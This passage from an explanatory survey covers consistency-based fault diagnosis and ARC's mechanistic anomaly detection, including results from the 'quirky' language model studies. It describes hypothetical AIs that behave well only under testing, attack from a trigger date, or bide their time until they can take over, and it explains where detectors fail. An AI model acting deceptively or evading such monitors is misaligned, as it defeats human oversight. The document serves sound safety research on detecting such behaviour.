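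The critic later withdrew the strongest form of this objection after thinking about logic circuits. Suppose a circuit almost always outputs 1. The reason might be statistical, for example that its last gate is an OR gate, which outputs 1 three times out of four on random inputs, and the gates before it are also biased towards 1. The reason might also be logical. Part of the circuit might test a mathematical claim on each input and output 1 if the claim holds, in which case the explanation has to include why the claim is true. A list of all the possible reasons for a circuit's behaviour has to include both kinds. The critic still expects very general versions of the theory to run into unprovable statements and deliberate scrambling, and would prefer ARC to study particular systems.

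Some evidence supports each view. The random-worlds method covers both deduction and frequencies, so a common framework is possible, but only for a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of the premises. Cumulant propagation works for a reasoner with limited time, but its statistical estimates can violate logical constraints. For example, it can give a negative estimate for a square.

Another researcher, who left ARC in January 2025, doubts that every true mathematical statement has a short explanation. One possible counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that such a grid exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe this, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple heuristic argument for it.

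### What an explanation may take for granted

The same researcher worried mainly about facts that a network learns from its training data. A language model continues "Eiffel" with "Tower" because people write it that way, and nothing in the weights explains why they do. An explanation has to take this usage as given. But if it could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone tests it, we couldn't use it to detect a model that only pretends to behave well. In default logic terms, we have to decide which facts belong in W.

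Searching for explanations could also waste effort. A network might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might then rediscover Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the network that matter for safety.

ARC gave firmer answers in 2026, and now aims to explain everything that is purely computational and to take facts as given only when they concern outside data. For instance, an estimator should be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing its queen reduces its chance of beating a particular opponent. ARC also no longer plans to decide in advance which details deserve an explanation, since the estimator can handle unstructured ones by spending more time on them.

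ARC wants to learn the simplest facts about the outside world from which it can derive the network's performance. A network can store "Tower follows Eiffel" in a tiny share of its weights, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC hasn't tested this idea, but plans to once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

Preferring simple facts brings back Goodman's "grue" problem, that what counts as simple depends on the language we use. We can measure simplicity within one network by counting weights, but a network with a different architecture might need many more weights to store the same fact.

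## Diagnosis from abnormality assumptions and mechanistic anomaly detection

We can estimate a network's average behaviour without knowing whether it reached a particular output in the usual way. Similarly, when a machine goes wrong, engineers can see what it did but not which part was responsible. One approach is to assume that every part works, then give up as few of these assumptions as the evidence allows. Some researchers hope to do the same for neural networks, by assuming that a network works as it did in training and looking for inputs on which it doesn't.

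### Presuming that every part works

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined this approach for any system of interacting components. The system description, SD, states how each component behaves when it is normal, using McCarthy's abnormality predicate. For a multiplier m, it includes

$$\text{multiplier}(m) \wedge \neg ab(m) \to \text{out}(m) = \text{in}_1(m) \times \text{in}_2(m).$$

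SD doesn't have to state what an abnormal multiplier does. If the observations, OBS, contradict the assumption that every component is normal, at least one component is faulty. A diagnosis is a set of components Δ such that

$$\text{SD} \cup \text{OBS} \cup \{\neg ab(c) : c \text{ is a component outside } \Delta\}$$

is consistent, and no smaller part of Δ has this property. In other words, we stop presuming that the components in Δ are normal, and this is just enough to remove the contradiction. The usual name for this is consistency-based diagnosis. If there is no contradiction to begin with, the only diagnosis is the empty set.

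Default logic gives the same results. We take SD and OBS as the facts and give each component c the default true : ¬ab(c) / ¬ab(c). Each extension then corresponds to one diagnosis.

### Three multipliers and two adders

The standard example is a circuit with five inputs, three set to 3 and two set to 2. Multipliers M1, M2 and M3 each receive a 3 and a 2, so each should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should output 12, but we measure 10 at A1 and 12 at A2.

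A conflict set is a set of components that can't all be normal, given the observations. There are two minimal ones:

1. {M1, M2, A1}. If M1 and M2 are normal, they both output 6. If A1 is normal too, it outputs 12, but we measured 10.
2. {M1, M3, A1, A2}. If M1 and A1 are normal, M1 outputs 6 and A1's total is 10, so M2 must have output 4. If M3 is normal, it outputs 6, and a normal A2 then outputs 4 + 6 = 10. But we measured 12.

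At least one component in each conflict set must be faulty. A set that contains a member of every conflict set is called a hitting set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. M1 and A1 belong to both conflict sets, so each is a diagnosis by itself. M2 belongs only to the first, so it needs a member of the second. Adding M1 or A1 would not be minimal, so the remaining diagnoses are {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}.

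| Diagnosis | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 output 4, and A1 added 4 + 6 |
| {A1} | A1 received 6 and 6 but output 10 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 output 4 and M3 output 8, so A1 added 6 + 4 and A2 added 4 + 8 |
| {M2, A2} | M2 output 4, and A2 received 4 and 6 but output 12 |

The reasoning is nonmonotonic. If we had measured only A1's output, the diagnoses would have been {M1}, {A1} and {M2}. None of them includes M3 or A2, so a sceptic would have concluded that both were normal. After measuring 12 at A2, the sceptic has to withdraw this conclusion, even though 12 is the correct value.

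Five components can be faulty in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The two measurements rule out only five of these, because any set that contains a diagnosis also fits the observations. A list of the minimal sets is therefore much shorter than a list of all the possibilities. In larger systems even the minimal list can be too long, since the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, as Siddiqi and Huang note.

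### Choosing what to measure next

Reiter's definition doesn't rank the four diagnoses. Working independently, de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, described diagnoses in much the same way but also used the probability that each component fails. Suppose every component has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others. A particular single fault is then 99 times as likely as a particular pair. If we consider only the four minimal diagnoses, the initial probabilities are 49.5% each for {M1} and {A1} and 0.5% each for the two pairs.

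The next step is to measure something inside the circuit. De Kleer and Williams choose the measurement that will leave the lowest entropy, or uncertainty about the diagnosis, on average. The entropy is currently 0.75, using natural logarithms.

| We measure the output of | {M1} predicts | {A1} predicts | {M2, M3} predicts | {M2, A2} predicts | Expected entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
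| M1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.06 |
| M2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.69 |
| M3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.72 |

When every diagnosis predicts a definite value, as here, the expected entropy after a measurement is the current entropy minus the entropy of the possible results. M1 is 4 with probability 0.495 and 6 with probability 0.505. The entropy of these results is 0.69, so the expected entropy is 0.06. M1 is the best choice because it is the only measurement that separates the two likely diagnoses.

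In 1987, de Kleer and Williams considered it an advantage that users only had to describe how components work, not how they fail. But without descriptions of failure, some absurd diagnoses are allowed. Suppose that three bulbs are connected in parallel to one battery, and only one lights. The obvious diagnosis is that the two dark bulbs are broken. Another is that the battery is dead and the lit bulb has a fault that makes it glow without power. Both diagnoses blame two components, so counting faults can't rule out the second. From 1989, researchers therefore added fault models, which list the ways a component can fail. A rule that a broken bulb never lights eliminates the second diagnosis.

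### Normal behaviour for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection extends this kind of reasoning to trained models. It means flagging an input on which a model's usual behaviour arises for a different reason than it did in training. The proposal comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when we can't rely on its outputs.) In outline, we

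1. collect cases in which we trust the model's behaviour,
2. find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that behaviour on those cases, and
3. flag a new input if the behaviour there no longer follows from the explanation.

For the second step, ARC had heuristic explanations in mind.

ARC's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. In all the trusted cases, the model predicts that the diamond will stay on camera because the diamond actually stays in the vault. If the model simulates the physics in detail, the explanation might have these steps:

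- the diamond's atoms stay in a stable arrangement,
- the cameras receive light reflected from those atoms, and
- so each frame shows the same diamond as the one before.

Now suppose we give the model a plan in which a robber takes the diamond and makes the cameras show an old recording. The model predicts the same images as before, but the cameras no longer receive light from the diamond, so the second step fails and we flag the plan. If the robber instead swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the first step fails. According to ARC, even an atom-for-atom replica wouldn't satisfy the explanation. The arrangement normally stays the same because small disturbances can't change it, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same.

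Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual things, such as a factory product with measurements far from the average. ARC is interested in unusual processing, where an input triggers a different mechanism in the model, which may happen even if the input looks ordinary. A strange input is acceptable if the model handles it in the usual way.

The same method might catch a model that behaves well only while being tested. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC discusses an AI that checks the date each day and attacks people from day 50 onwards. If training covers only the first 40 days, the AI does no harm in training. An explanation of its good behaviour has to include the step "the day is always before 50". This step fails on day 50, so we can flag the AI's behaviour without knowing what it is about to do.

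### Where the comparison with circuits breaks down

The steps of such an explanation play the same role as the assumptions that components are normal. De Kleer and Williams even allowed the parts of a system to be steps in a logical inference. But there are three important differences.

An engineer has a design that specifies what each component should do, but for a neural network we have only the weights, and every unit always computes exactly what its weights specify. If we used the weights as the system description, no observation would contradict it, so the only diagnosis would be the empty set, even during a robbery. "Normal" therefore has to mean "as in the trusted cases", and someone has to work out which regularities in those cases matter.

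The assumptions are also statistical. A multiplier that receives 3 and 2 either outputs 6 or is faulty, but a neuron's activity varies from one input to the next. Suppose we track 10,000 normally distributed quantities inside a network and flag any that is more than three standard deviations from its average. Each quantity would be flagged on about 0.27% of ordinary inputs, so we would expect about 27 false alarms per ordinary input.

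Xu suggests that with a million trusted cases, we could flag anything we had never seen before and still have a false alarm rate of about one in a million. This works for a single quantity if new inputs come from the same distribution, because the chance that a new value is higher than all million previous ones is about one in a million. With 10,000 such checks, however, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 1%. If the distribution changes, there is no such limit. For example, a model trained before 2024 has never processed a date from that year, and we don't want an alarm every time one appears.

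Finally, an anomaly may produce exactly the expected output. In the circuit, if M2 and M3 are both faulty, A2 can still output the correct total of 12 by adding 4 and 8 instead of 6 and 6. We suspect M3 only because A1's output was wrong. If both outputs had been 12, we would have had no reason to suspect anything. Someone who tampers with sensors tries to make every reading look right, so we have to check the values inside the model. We can easily read all of a network's internal values, whereas the engineer has to choose which wire to measure, but it is hard to know what those values should be.

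### Tests on "quirky" language models

To test anomaly detectors, researchers need models that have two known ways of behaving. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it should accept 21 + 34 = 65 and reject 21 + 34 = 55.

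Their detector starts with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity at one layer and predict whether a statement is true. For each question, the outputs of the probes at all the layers form a list of numbers, x. The detector learns the average μ and the covariances Σ of these lists from Alice's easy questions. It then scores a new question by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

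which measures how far x is from the average while allowing for correlations. Suppose that two numbers have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The pair (2, 2) then has a distance of about 2, but (2, −2) has a distance of about 9, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

Mallen and colleagues tested whether the detector could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best kinds of probe averaged 0.95. AUROC was almost 1 on the arithmetic tasks but as low as 0.79 on a task about authors, which was hard for the models to learn.

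A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones if anomalies are rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector, set to catch 90% of the anomalies, also flags about 15% of the normal cases. With one anomaly in every 1,000 inputs, there would be about 150 false alarms for each anomaly.

### Harder versions of the test

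The test was also flawed because the detector saw only prompts with the name "Alice" in training, so it could do well just by noticing a different name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tried to correct this by replacing the two names with 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The detector trained on four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 other names of each kind. With a Mahalanobis detector on the language model Mistral 7B, this change made anomalies harder to detect, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

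They then compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some directly used activations, the values inside the network. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if we altered some of those values. The table gives the average AUROC over all tasks, using the best scoring rule where there were several.

| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
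|---|---|---|
| activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| attribution | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| how easily changes inside the model mislead a probe | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler parts | not reported | 0.74 |
| a probe trained to recognise misconceptions | 0.64 | not reported |
| how much the answer shifts when the prompt is rephrased | 0.51 | not reported |

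These detectors learned only from trusted cases. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test cases did slightly better, averaging 0.79 on Llama. Using test cases is realistic if it is acceptable to improve a detector gradually, but not if we have to catch the first anomaly.

The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
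|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| whether a city has over 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The "best" columns are optimistic, because picking the best detector requires knowing which inputs were anomalous. Llama barely learned to answer differently for Bob on certain tasks, which explains some of its low scores, but not those on city populations or reviews, where it did learn the difference. In a follow-up, EleutherAI, the research group that ran both studies, called the Llama results discouraging. It found that detection worked well when the activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and that they were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

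Johnston and colleagues also tested anomalies that produce the expected output, which can happen because Bob's methods sometimes give the same correct answer as the other character's. On these questions, one activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.84 with Mistral, compared with 0.81 on questions where the characters disagree. With Llama, the two scores were 0.76 and 0.77. The detector can therefore detect anomalies even when the answer is correct.

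It is less clear what the detectors respond to. On modular addition, Mistral behaved almost the same for both characters, yet detectors scored highly. They may have been responding to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to how the model computed its answer. The scores of several activation-based detectors were also almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers, so these methods were probably picking up the same signal.

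These detectors only checked whether the model's internal activity was statistically unusual. None used an explanation of the model's behaviour, so the results provide little evidence about whether ARC's proposal would work. Attribution comes closer to an explanation because it concerns what causes the answer. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that its attribution-based methods didn't consistently do better than detectors that used only activations.

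### What counts as the same reason?

Another problem for explanation-based detection is how detailed the explanation should be. Filan gives the example of someone who learns chess after playing other board games. In general terms, the person is still reasoning as before, by working out which moves lead to a win. But an explanation this general might also cover an AI that always does whatever serves its goals, behaving well until it can take over. When it attacked, it would still be following its usual mechanism. Almost any new situation, however, would violate a very detailed explanation.

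Xu accepts that this is a serious objection. He hopes that the right level of detail will separate the cases that should raise an alarm from those that should not. A model that learned to add small numbers and uses the same procedure on larger ones should not raise an alarm. An AI journalist should not raise one when it reports an unexpected coup in its usual way, but should if it starts inventing the news. Engineers also choose a level of detail when they treat an adder as one component or as a collection of logic gates. They can use whichever level suits the repair, because a faulty gate also makes the adder faulty. Nobody has shown that explanations of a network at different levels would identify the same inputs as anomalous.

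In 2022, ARC was spending about a third of its research on using explanations to detect anomalies. It suggested backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, as a simple first test. The detector's designers would have to commit to a method before an attacker chose how to insert the backdoor. In June 2026, a researcher at ARC wrote in an overview that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. The researcher couldn't describe how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, although many colleagues were still optimistic. The overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as the only optional part of ARC's plan.
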